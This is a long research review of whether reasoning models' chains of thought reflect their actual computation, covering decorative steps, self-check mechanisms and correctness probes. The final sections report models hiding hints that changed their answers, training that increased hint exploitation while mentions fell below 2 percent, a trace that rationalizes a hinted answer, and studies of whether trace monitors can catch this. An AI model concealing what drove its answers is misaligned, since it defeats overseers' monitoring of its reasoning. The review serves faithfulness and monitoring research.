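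Rows of dots did not raise accuracy on any set, so this model gained nothing from the extra passes alone. Rewording the chains hardly changed accuracy either, so it is unlikely that they helped through a code hidden in the choice of words. Lanham and colleagues caution that they could not independently check how the model reached its answers, so each test can rule out only one way for a chain to be unfaithful.

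### Steps that can replace each other

Removing or altering one step at a time can give misleading results for self-checks, because a check often reaches the same answer a second way. Suppose a model calculates 369 seats by multiplying and subtracting, then confirms the number by a different method. If a researcher deletes either the calculation or the check, the model can still take 369 from the other. Neither deletion changes the answer, so the test would class both passages as useless, even though the model needs one of them.

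In a blog post, Zhao, Sun and colleagues describe this as the difference between "and" and "or". An "and" step produces the answer only together with the steps before it, so damage to any of them changes the result. An "or" step can produce the answer even if the earlier steps fail. They argue that earlier research could detect only "and" steps because it left the rest of the trace intact, and that it might therefore wrongly classify a genuine check as unfaithful.

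### The True-Thinking Score

The True-Thinking Score, which Zhao and colleagues use to identify decorative steps, is meant to detect both kinds. They treat each sentence as a step, shift each number in it by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, and delete steps that contain no numbers. They add "The final result is" after the step and measure the probability, P, of the answer that the model gave with its full, unedited trace.

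necessity = P(earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The vertical bars take the absolute value of each difference, so a step that pushes the model away from its answer scores the same as one that pushes it toward that answer by the same amount.

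Take the check from the invented trace about the hall: "369 + 39 = 408, and 408 ÷ 24 = 17." An altered version might read "371 + 38 = 406, and 407 ÷ 26 = 19." Suppose the model gives 369 these probabilities:

| | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The score is the average of 0.02 and 0.58, or 0.30. A necessity test alone would have given 0.02 and made the check look nearly useless, because the earlier calculation already supports 369. The second row shows that the check can restore the answer when that calculation is wrong. If the model did not use the check, the probability in the second row might be 0.040 with the intact check and 0.038 with the altered one. With an equally small difference in the first row, the score would be 0.002.

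### How many steps score near zero?

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it shifts the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces were decorative. The share was about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were self-checks.

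Zhao and colleagues report in a blog post that about 12 percent of self-verification steps scored below 0.005 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 21 percent did in a small version of Nemotron. Most of these steps therefore had at least some measurable effect, though the threshold is very low. One low-scoring check comes from a problem about the side of an octagon. The model had already reached 4.14 inches when it wrote that it would compute 10√2 − 10 "more accurately." It used more decimal places, got 4.1421356, and rounded this to 4.14 again.

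These shares are uncertain in both directions. When the researchers looked inside the network for what distinguishes influential steps, they could hardly tell steps scoring below 0.03 from steps scoring zero, so a threshold of 0.005 may be too strict. But the score measures only the answer the model would give immediately after a step. If the first line of a long calculation supplies a number that the model needs ten lines later, the model can't yet produce the answer after that first line, with or without the right number, so a vital step may score near zero. Consistent with this, later steps scored higher on average. The problem is smaller for a check of a candidate answer, because the answer is already in the text.

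### Removing the low-scoring steps

If low-scoring steps do nothing, a model should be able to answer correctly without them. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces, and the model kept most of its accuracy when it answered from the rest. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own traces after removing half of the steps. On new MATH problems, it still got 88 percent right, and the paper's table shows that its traces shrank from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third. The paper's text calls this a 66 percent reduction, but 66 percent seems to be the share that remained. On GSM8K, an easier set of grade-school problems, the traces became 20 percent shorter and accuracy rose from 76 to 87 percent.

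The savings show that the model didn't need some of the text in these traces, but the removed checks may not have been ceremonial, since even a check that would catch an error is unnecessary when the answer is already right.

### Making a model use a check it had ignored

Zhao and colleagues also tried to change whether a model uses a step. They averaged a model's activations at steps that scored above 0.9 and subtracted the average at steps that scored zero, which gave them a direction in activation space. Adding this direction while the model processes a step should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting it should have the opposite effect.

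They first applied the direction to altered steps that a model had ignored while still reaching the right answer. If the model began to follow these steps, its answers should become wrong. On one set of competition problems, 55 percent of the Qwen model's answers became wrong with the direction added, compared with 4 percent with a random vector. The effect was weaker in a Llama model, at 17.6 percent compared with 3.5 percent.

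The researchers then tested self-checks in which every step had scored below 0.005. When they altered the numbers in the steps before the check, the model gave a wrong answer even though the check was still correct. Adding the direction at the check's tokens corrected up to about 51 percent of these answers, so the text of these ineffective checks evidently contained information the model could use.

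The 51 percent comes from the layer where the method worked best. All the answers were wrong to begin with, so any disturbance could only help. In a related test that also started from wrong answers, random vectors corrected 21 to 77 percent of them, depending on the model and problem set. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the related one applied the vector to a misleading step, and disrupting such a step can help regardless of what the vector contains.

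### Removing one sentence at a time

The True-Thinking Score requires a model's full trace and the probabilities of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, used a less demanding test that also works on commercial models. They asked a model to solve a problem step by step, removed one sentence from its response, and asked for the answer again. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6-R, on 486 medical questions, only 1.7 percent of removals changed the answer. When given the question and just one sentence from its response, the model repeated its original answer 88.9 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning.

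But the text they edited was a prompted explanation in the visible response, not a reasoning trace. For each retest, they showed the model the question again, followed by the remaining sentences. A capable model can solve the question a second time, so the result shows that it can answer without the removed sentence, but that sentence may still have played a part in the original answer. A model that also reasons in a hidden trace could have worked out the answer there.

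The remaining sentences may also contain most of the solution. In one example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 7, and she sells the rest for $2 each. Claude wrote that 9 eggs remained and that 9 × $2 = $18. Removing the first step leaves $18 in the text, and removing the second leaves only an easy multiplication to do. But without its subtraction step, Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, answered $32, the price of all 16 eggs.

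Testing one sentence at a time can greatly understate the value of the whole text. In another result, writing out steps raised the accuracy of the model Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics problems by 94 points, yet only about 1 percent of removals changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty use the term "scaffolding" for this pattern, in which a model needs the steps as a whole but almost no single one of them.

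They consider redundancy as an explanation. If a text contains k independent routes to the answer, they argue, removing one sentence breaks at most one route, so at most a share 1/k of removals should change the answer. For GPT-5.4 on judging whether reviews were positive, the share was 0.1 percent. They infer that the text would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But a limit of 1/k means the text could have at most 1,000 routes. Two complete routes are enough to bring the share down to zero, because removing any one sentence leaves at least one route intact. A better test of redundancy would remove together all the sentences that carry the same information.

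High rates of change are also hard to interpret. Basu and Chakraborty found that 91 percent of removals changed the answer on mathematics problems for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, and they suggest that reinforcement learning makes models depend on their steps. But some high rates come with very low accuracy. Nemotron-Ultra's answers to the medical questions changed after 73 percent of removals, and only 26 percent of its original answers were right. An unstable model, or a program that misreads the model's answers, would also produce a high rate of change and low accuracy. During development, correcting such a program lowered Claude's rate of change on a task about news topics from 73 to 3.5 percent and raised its accuracy from 27 to 86 percent. Showing each model its complete text again would measure how often answers change when no steps are removed.

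### Planting errors in newer models

In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini (2026) planted errors in the chains of thought of eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. The 1,320 trials covered 30 problems and four kinds of edit: a wrong calculation, reversed logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. In about a fifth of the trials, the answer did not change, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. Saffarini classed 56.1 percent of trials as faithful, and the rest fit neither description. The faithful share was 67 to 69 percent for the newest large models and 35 to 42 percent for the smallest ones.

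*Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, a companion paper by Saffarini, edits the model's "own CoT". For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are chat models without a separate trace, this must mean a prompted explanation. It probably means the same for GPT-5, because OpenAI does not show outsiders GPT-5's full traces. Each model also had to give two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch, so the experiment partly tests how well models follow instructions.

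Of the main experiments so far, only the True-Thinking Score comes from reasoning models' own traces. The others mostly concern explanations that a model wrote on request, so they provide weaker evidence about self-checks in traces.

### The line that states the answer

An edit may change the answer just because it changes a number that the model copies. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models GSM8K problems along with their worked solutions, which end with a line such as "The answer is 18." Qwen2.5-3B got 97 percent of the problems right with these solutions. Altering the first or middle third of a solution made no real difference, but altering the last third lowered accuracy to 21 percent, so the answer seemed to depend entirely on the final steps.

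Garcia then removed the answer line and kept the rest. Altering the last third now lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent. In another experiment, the model got 95 percent right when the working was wrong but the answer line was correct, and 40 percent right when the reverse was true. The model could solve only 6 percent of the problems from the question alone, so it depended heavily on the text, mostly on the answer line.

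Copying could also inflate the True-Thinking Score of a self-check. In the worked example, the altered check contains 371 where the original has 369, and a model that copied whichever number appeared, without following the arithmetic, would produce a high score. Copying would help explain why later steps score higher, since a trace usually states its answer near the end.

### When keeping the answer is the right response

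Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's reasoning and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model was not using that reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) treats the same outcome as a success. The researchers put an unhelpful thought at the start of a trace and let the model continue. A model that always recovers should do at least as well as it does without the inserted thought. A model with excellent self-checks would therefore look unfaithful in the first experiment and reliable in the second.

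Reading what the model writes after the error can separate the two explanations. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of four reasoning models. Qwen3-4B often corrected these errors openly, in what look like working checks. Its trace recovered from the error in 42.7 percent of GSM8K problems and 81.9 percent of MATH500 problems.

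The other three models, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, openly corrected fewer than 6 percent of the errors on GSM8K. But in 55 to 78 percent of cases, the trace ended with a wrong result and the model then gave the right answer. In one example, the trace concluded that the answer was $20, and the model answered $18. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, which suggests that the models were not simply solving the problem afresh after finishing the trace. Recording only final answers would not distinguish these silent recoveries from Qwen's open corrections.

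Models were much worse at recovering from their own errors. In unedited GSM8K traces, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong result 17.5 percent of the time, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of these cases. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that models accept their own errors more readily than those of others.

Saffarini also asked models whether a corrupted text contained an error. They said yes in only 1.5 percent of trials without a hint and 4.1 percent with one. If these rates are accurate, models that kept their answers unchanged in that study had seldom noticed an error they could report. But the rate rose above 95 percent when the text followed a "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, which Saffarini attributes to simple text matching. Because the result depends so much on layout, it is a poor guide to how well these models check.

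Garcia's test shows good checking more clearly. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer line every time, even though the working above it was correct. Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong line 1 percent of the time and got 94 percent of the problems right. Since it could solve only 30 percent of them from the question alone, it must often have used the correct working to reject the wrong line.

### Do larger models rely on their steps more?

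Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, which seems to conflict with the probe evidence that larger models settle on their answers earlier. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports that probes can often predict a chat model's answer before it writes any reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of their eight sets, writing out steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

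Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. The evidence that large models settle on an answer early comes mainly from multiple-choice questions that test recall, while Zhao and colleagues used mathematics problems, where a model usually has to calculate. The two methods also measure different things, since a probe may read an answer that the model is not committed to. The trend in the True-Thinking Score is also rough. The eight models come from different developers, and Kimi-K2.6 has more decorative steps than a Nemotron model about an eighth of its size.

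A higher score also isn't always better. A model that follows every number it reads will score higher than one that notices altered numbers and disregards them. Larger models have fewer decorative steps, which is evidence that the text influences them, but not that they are better at checking it.

Lanham and colleagues tested models of different sizes on sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to separate the effects of model size and problem difficulty. Written steps changed the answer less often in larger models and, at any given model size, on easier sums. Most likely, a model relies on its steps when the problem is hard for it.

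## What happens inside a model when it checks a result?

Several small models check arithmetic by comparing numbers that already appear in the text. This catches an error if the text also contains the right number, but not if it repeats the same wrong one. Models' activations also carry information about whether an answer is right, although it is less clear how much the models use it.

Much of this research concerns attention heads. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head determines how much information a token takes from each earlier token. Researchers can switch a head off, or they can use patching, which means recording activations while the model processes one text and inserting them while it processes another. If the model's verdict changes, the altered part probably helps produce that verdict.

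### Matching numbers instead of recalculating

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters word problems with finished solutions. Each problem required adding two single-digit numbers, and the solution stated the sum twice, for example as "5 + 8 = 13" and then as "Jane has 13 apples." The researchers created flawed solutions by putting a wrong number in one or both places, and paired each with a correct solution. The model had to complete a sentence calling each solution valid or invalid, and got credit for a pair only if it judged both correctly.

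| Model | Wrong number in the equation only | Same wrong number in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 41% |

Detection, the difference between how often a model rejects wrong results and right ones, can't be higher than these scores, so for repeated errors it was at most 0.03 in the model specialized in mathematics. Yet all four models gave the correct sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

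To explain this, Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for the connections inside each network that most affected the verdict. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce the model's behavior. These included what the researchers call consistency heads, which link the digits of the final answer to the digits of the earlier sum when the two match. The heads respond the same way to "13" and "13" as to "16" and "16."

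While each model read a solution with the same error in both places, the researchers then patched these heads with attention patterns recorded from a solution whose two numbers disagreed. All four models became much better at rejecting the repeated errors. This shows that the heads can control the verdict, but the experiment probably exaggerates their normal strength because the researchers had to multiply the inserted patterns by more than three.

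The models don't use their own correct sum because it becomes available too late. The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, but probes could usually read the correct sum only in the upper layers, and information moves only upward within a single pass. Phi-3-Mini was the only model whose middle layers already contained much information about the sum, and it was also the best at catching repeated errors. With only four models, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the explanation.

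A further intervention in Qwen2.5-1.5B supports it more directly. The researchers copied activations from layer 22, where the sum was available, into layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 points, with little loss on solutions where only the equation was wrong.

Writing the calculation out again can create the same shortcut. If a model writes "5 + 8 is 13, not 16," its lower layers can compare the new sum with the old one on the next pass. The models in this experiment had to give a verdict at once, so the finding mainly applies to bare remarks such as "Yes, that's right," not to checks that repeat the calculation. Bare remarks are ineffective at catching repeated errors. The finding also covers only the link from result to verdict, since the models had no answer to revise.

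### Three heads that a check depends on

Comparing numbers can also be the right test. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used R1-Zero's training method to teach Qwen2.5-3B to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 ÷ 20. Training made the format so regular that the researchers knew exactly where each verdict would appear.

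Researchers found 33 attention heads, out of 576, that directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number when the model reached a correct result. They took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and switched these heads off whenever the model was about to write a verdict. The model almost always rejected its correct solution and kept searching. Switching off just three heads in layer 17 had the same effect.

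This experiment bears on both links of a working check, from result to verdict and from verdict to action. Without the heads, a correct result no longer led to a positive verdict, so the model didn't stop and answer. But every puzzle in the test contained a correct solution, so the experiment shows that the model needs these heads to accept a right result, not that it needs them to reject a wrong one. Most attempts in a typical trace fail, so the model may write "not" by default when it has no sign of a match.

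*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) sets out conditions for such experiments. Researchers should confirm that they have removed only the intended head, use a measure that can rise or fall, and compare the effect with that of matched heads on data they did not use to choose the heads. Lee, Sun and colleagues switched off each head's own output weights, which isolates the heads well, and used randomly chosen heads for comparison. Random heads are a weaker control than matched ones here because the researchers had selected the three heads by switching off progressively more heads until the check failed. They found that switching off other small sets of heads also disabled the check, and they don't claim to have found the whole mechanism.

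The Countdown check has a weakness similar to the one in the word problems. If the target were 28 and the model wrote 40 + 14 − 20 = 28, when the result is really 34, a head that compared the written 28 with the target would probably register a match. The comparison works in this puzzle because the question supplies the target and the model usually calculates correctly. Lee, Sun and colleagues point out that many tasks supply nothing to compare a result with, so a model would have to check it against its general knowledge.

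The mechanism seems to exist before reinforcement learning. Given five worked puzzles, the original Qwen2.5-3B solved new ones in the same format. Switching off the larger group of heads nearly always disrupted its verdicts, at least temporarily. The three heads from layer 17 mattered less than in the trained model, so training may have concentrated the check in them.

In a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, the check was much harder to disable. After the researchers switched off 351 of the model's 1,920 attention heads, it usually rejected a correct solution at first but then recovered. In one case it wrote, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." This remark corrected a false verdict, although remarks like it often look ceremonial. The recovery suggests that the model has more than one way to check a result.

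### Signs that an answer is right

In longer traces, researchers have mostly looked for information about correctness without tracing the computation that produces it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. They divided each trace at expressions such as "wait" and "double-check," and used another language model to judge whether the answer in each part was correct. They then trained a probe to predict this judgment from the activations at the end of the part, whereas the probes discussed earlier predicted which answer a model would give.

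The usual measure of such a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output, the AUROC was 0.84 on the MATH problems and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it exceeded 0.9 on the AIME, although that test had only 25 problems. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems often worked on another, but one trained on grade-school mathematics scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, little better than chance.

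The information also appeared before the model had written the answer. A tenth of the way through a passage, the Llama model's probe was right about 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent at its best. But about 77 percent of the intermediate answers were right, so a program that approved every answer would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC is better evidence, because approving everything would score only 0.5. The same method worked much less well on an ordinary chat version of Llama, so training on long traces may strengthen the signal.

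Zhang and colleagues then ended each trace at the first answer whose probe score reached a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the Llama model used 24 percent fewer tokens on MATH and got 88.2 percent of the problems right, compared with 88.6 percent for full traces. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19 percent fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to 5 points less accurate for the same reduction in tokens.

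The researchers conclude that reasoning models contain information about correctness but fail to use it efficiently. The savings support the claim of inefficiency. They don't show that the model's checks don't use this information at all, because most of the omitted checks were probably of right answers. A more direct test would measure whether a model is more likely to abandon an answer when the probe rates it as wrong. The study shows that a model has information its verdict could depend on, but doesn't test whether the verdict depends on that information or whether the answer depends on the verdict.

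### What the probes may be reading

A probe can predict errors by detecting that a problem is hard, without any information about the particular answer. Trace length and frequent backtracking also indicate difficulty. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a program that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of checking and backtracking. On hard mathematics problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning models, while the program's was 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. Combining the two gave better predictions than the text features alone, so the activations added a little information.

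Subhnil and colleagues also restarted the models from many points in their failed traces to find where a right answer had become unlikely. In some traces, the model could still have succeeded until one particular step. The probe rated 81 percent of the larger model's traces of this kind as more likely right than wrong. None of the individual probes they tested located the decisive step better than a rule based only on trace length. A signal that something is wrong may therefore do little to help find what to repair.

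Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for looped models. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to a prediction that already accounted for the question's difficulty. But they could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, so difficulty is not the whole explanation.

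### Does the model act on the signal?

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's stated confidence can fail to reflect the information it holds internally about its errors. They studied nine models with up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all of them ordinary chat models. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe of the model's internal activations distinguished right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.95. But the model expressed nearly the same confidence in both, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

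The researchers tried to improve the model's answers by choosing the attempt that the probe rated highest out of 12. This gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a random attempt and 75 percent for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 attempts was right in 88 percent of cases, so a probe that separated right from wrong attempts at the same problem should have done much better. The probe's high AUROC probably came largely from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones.

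Altering the activations did not help much either. Subtracting the direction associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 points in the main test. When the researchers mixed the model's activations equally with those from a correct solution, accuracy fell from 65 percent to zero because the model stopped writing coherently. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal." But the mixing seems to have damaged the model generally, so it shows little about the signal. Removing a signal that warns of an error also shouldn't be expected to correct the error. A test of self-checking would have to measure whether changing the signal changes the model's verdict.

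*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, answered 7,227 factual questions without a written reasoning trace. The researchers showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and then asked for a second answer. The model approved 98 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones, so detection, the difference between these rates, was about 0.30. It changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27 percent of the wrong ones it had approved.

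That difference suggests a strong link between verdict and answer. The researchers did not set the verdicts by hand, however, so the two may share a cause. About a third of the changed answers were right, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent.

Probes could already read much of the coming verdict at the line break after the answer, before the model received the instruction to check. To find out whether the model used this information, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the activations for the answer, which almost eliminated the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 30, brought back about 74 percent of this ability. Probes could also read the verdict at two later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect.

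Removing only the activations at the line break changed nothing, because the last token of the answer carried similar information. The main results also held for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may use the same kind of signal to decide when to backtrack, but they did not test any reasoning models.

Phan and colleagues planted arithmetic errors in reasoning traces. They took the average activations after corrupted traces that still led to a right answer and subtracted the average after clean traces. The resulting direction corresponds to words such as "Wait" and "Nope." Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school problems with planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent. The direction can therefore influence whether a model recovers from an error.

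On problems without planted errors, the same change had much less effect, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 94.3 to 95.0 percent. Phan and colleagues suggest that a direction derived from simple arithmetic slips helps little when a model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem, and that adding it at every step can make the model revise correct work.

Researchers have followed the computation behind a check most precisely on the simplest tasks. Studies of individual attention heads cover short sums and one puzzle, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Interventions in larger models, of up to 32 billion parameters, cover factual questions answered without a reasoning trace and traces whose errors are mostly artificial. None of these experiments follows the computation behind an ordinary "Wait, let me verify" in a long trace by a model as large as the full R1,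 which is far larger than any of the models studied.

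## Do traces report what produced the answer?

A reasoning trace can mislead a reader by leaving out something that changed the answer, or by describing work that the model didn't do. Omissions are common when the missing information was easy to use, such as a hint that states the answer, and rare when the model had to write out steps to use it. The clearest cases of work that a model described but didn't do come from experiments that followed the calculation inside the network.

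### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers usually test for omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers. Both were chat models that explained their answers on request.

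Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to reasoning models. The researchers asked questions from MMLU and GPQA with and without a hint that pointed to one option. If a model switched to that option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, lists the six kinds of hint:

- an opinion from someone else, such as an expert
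- an answer the model had supposedly given before
- a visual pattern that marks one option
- an answer in the question's metadata
- grading code that accepts only one answer
- an answer obtained through unauthorized access

When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

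Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward made the traces only modestly more faithful before the improvement leveled off. An outcome reward gives a model no reason to mention a hint. Young also describes a result in which this training made models use hints more often to earn rewards, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times when given the five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the trace as openly relying on the hint in 70 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size.

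R1's rate was 75 percent, almost double the figure in Anthropic's study. Young's hints were more explicit, and the study may also have used a different version of R1 and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rate depends heavily on how a study decides what counts as an acknowledgment, as a comparison with Young's second method shows. That method first searched for key phrases and used a panel of models only for traces without them.

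| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 36% | 69% |
| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| Answer in the metadata | 70% | 60% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| Answer from unauthorized access | 79% | 88% |

The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, while the judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Many traces seem to have mentioned the opinion and then presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

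Young's figures may exaggerate concealment somewhat. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, and Young counted every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint. Some of those switches would have happened by chance, so there would have been no influence from the hint to report in the trace.

Young's data also show why tests of visible explanations are a poor guide to traces. A search for key phrases found references to the hint in about 88 percent of the traces but only 29 percent of the final responses. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their responses, but responses that state an answer without giving reasons would produce the same gap.

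### Does an easy hint need a mention?

A model given the hint "the answer is C" can use it in a single pass, so writing the hint down wouldn't help it reach the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that statements in a trace generally serve some function in the reasoning, and that models may leave out a hint because mentioning it brings no benefit. The post also argues that a hint may nudge reasoning that still helps to determine the answer, so traces that omit the hint are often not pure rationalizations.

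In a related objection, Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at the same time, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Models were also much more likely to mention the hint when given more computing power.

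This is a good explanation of why models omit hints, but the omission still misleads readers. Someone who reads a page of argument for option C, and isn't told that the prompt gave C as the answer, will misjudge how much the argument contributed to the model's answer.

If models omit hints from their traces because the hints are easy to use, harder hints should leave more evidence there. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this prediction. METR began with the hints that Anthropic had used in its tests of Claude. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer, so METR switched to mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers. It kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right when given a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint.

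METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one of the harder ones, the model reads an email exchange, solves a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta, and adds 4 to the result. METR measured how well each model could solve each clue without writing out any reasoning first. Every model could solve the three clues METR had copied from Anthropic this way, with at least 99 percent confidence.

METR applied two standards to the traces. The strict standard required the trace to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed standard also accepted a trace that showed every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2" and the trace describes seeing 8 times 2 in a dream, works out 16, and later adds 7. This trace fails the strict standard because it gives a false source, but passes the relaxed one because it shows the calculation.

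The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with complex clues, but they almost never failed the relaxed standard when they needed to write out their reasoning. METR examined 21,272 traces from such cases and found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

A second model, OpenAI's o3, then judged from the problem, trace and answer whether a model had used a clue. It detected 99.3 percent of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the traces in which the model had solved the problem itself. It was about as accurate with trivial clues, even though the traces often didn't mention them. o3 probably detected many of these cases from the missing derivation, since the model couldn't solve the problems itself.

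Detection would be harder if the model could write a convincing derivation. False alarms would also matter more if clue use were rare. If one trace in 100 used a clue, a detector with these error rates would flag about five of the 100, and about four of those five would not have used a clue.

METR also used an unusual prompt that pushed models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had ignored many of them more than 85 percent of the time. That prompt might also have led the models to mention the clues. METR reports that the results held up under modest attempts to make models hide their reasoning.

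The newest hint results agree about simple hints. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families and found that they often followed simple hints without disclosing them. When a hint required calculation, the models chose its answer about as often as they would have without the hint. The more complex hints therefore had little hidden influence, but this result is weaker evidence than METR's about how openly models use the hard hints they do follow.

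Dhoot separates how often a model follows a hint from how often it conceals a hint that it followed. Two models can differ widely on both rates and still have the same share of answers with a hidden influence. For example, a model that follows 40 percent of hints and conceals the hint in 10 percent of those cases has a hidden influence in 4 percent of its answers, and so does a model that follows 5 percent and conceals 80 percent of those.

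Dhoot also quotes a Claude Opus 4.8 trace that arrives at option A and continues, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The wording suggests that D was the hinted answer. The passage looks like a self-check, but it starts from the conclusion it is supposed to test. The words "to justify D" reveal the purpose, and without them the sentence would look like any other reconsideration.

METR's result also applies to self-checks. If a check requires a long calculation, a model will normally have to write the calculation down to do it, so a trace without the calculation is good evidence that the model didn't do the check. This doesn't hold for checks that a model can do in a single pass, which will become more common as models learn to do more without writing.

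### Opposite questions, same answer

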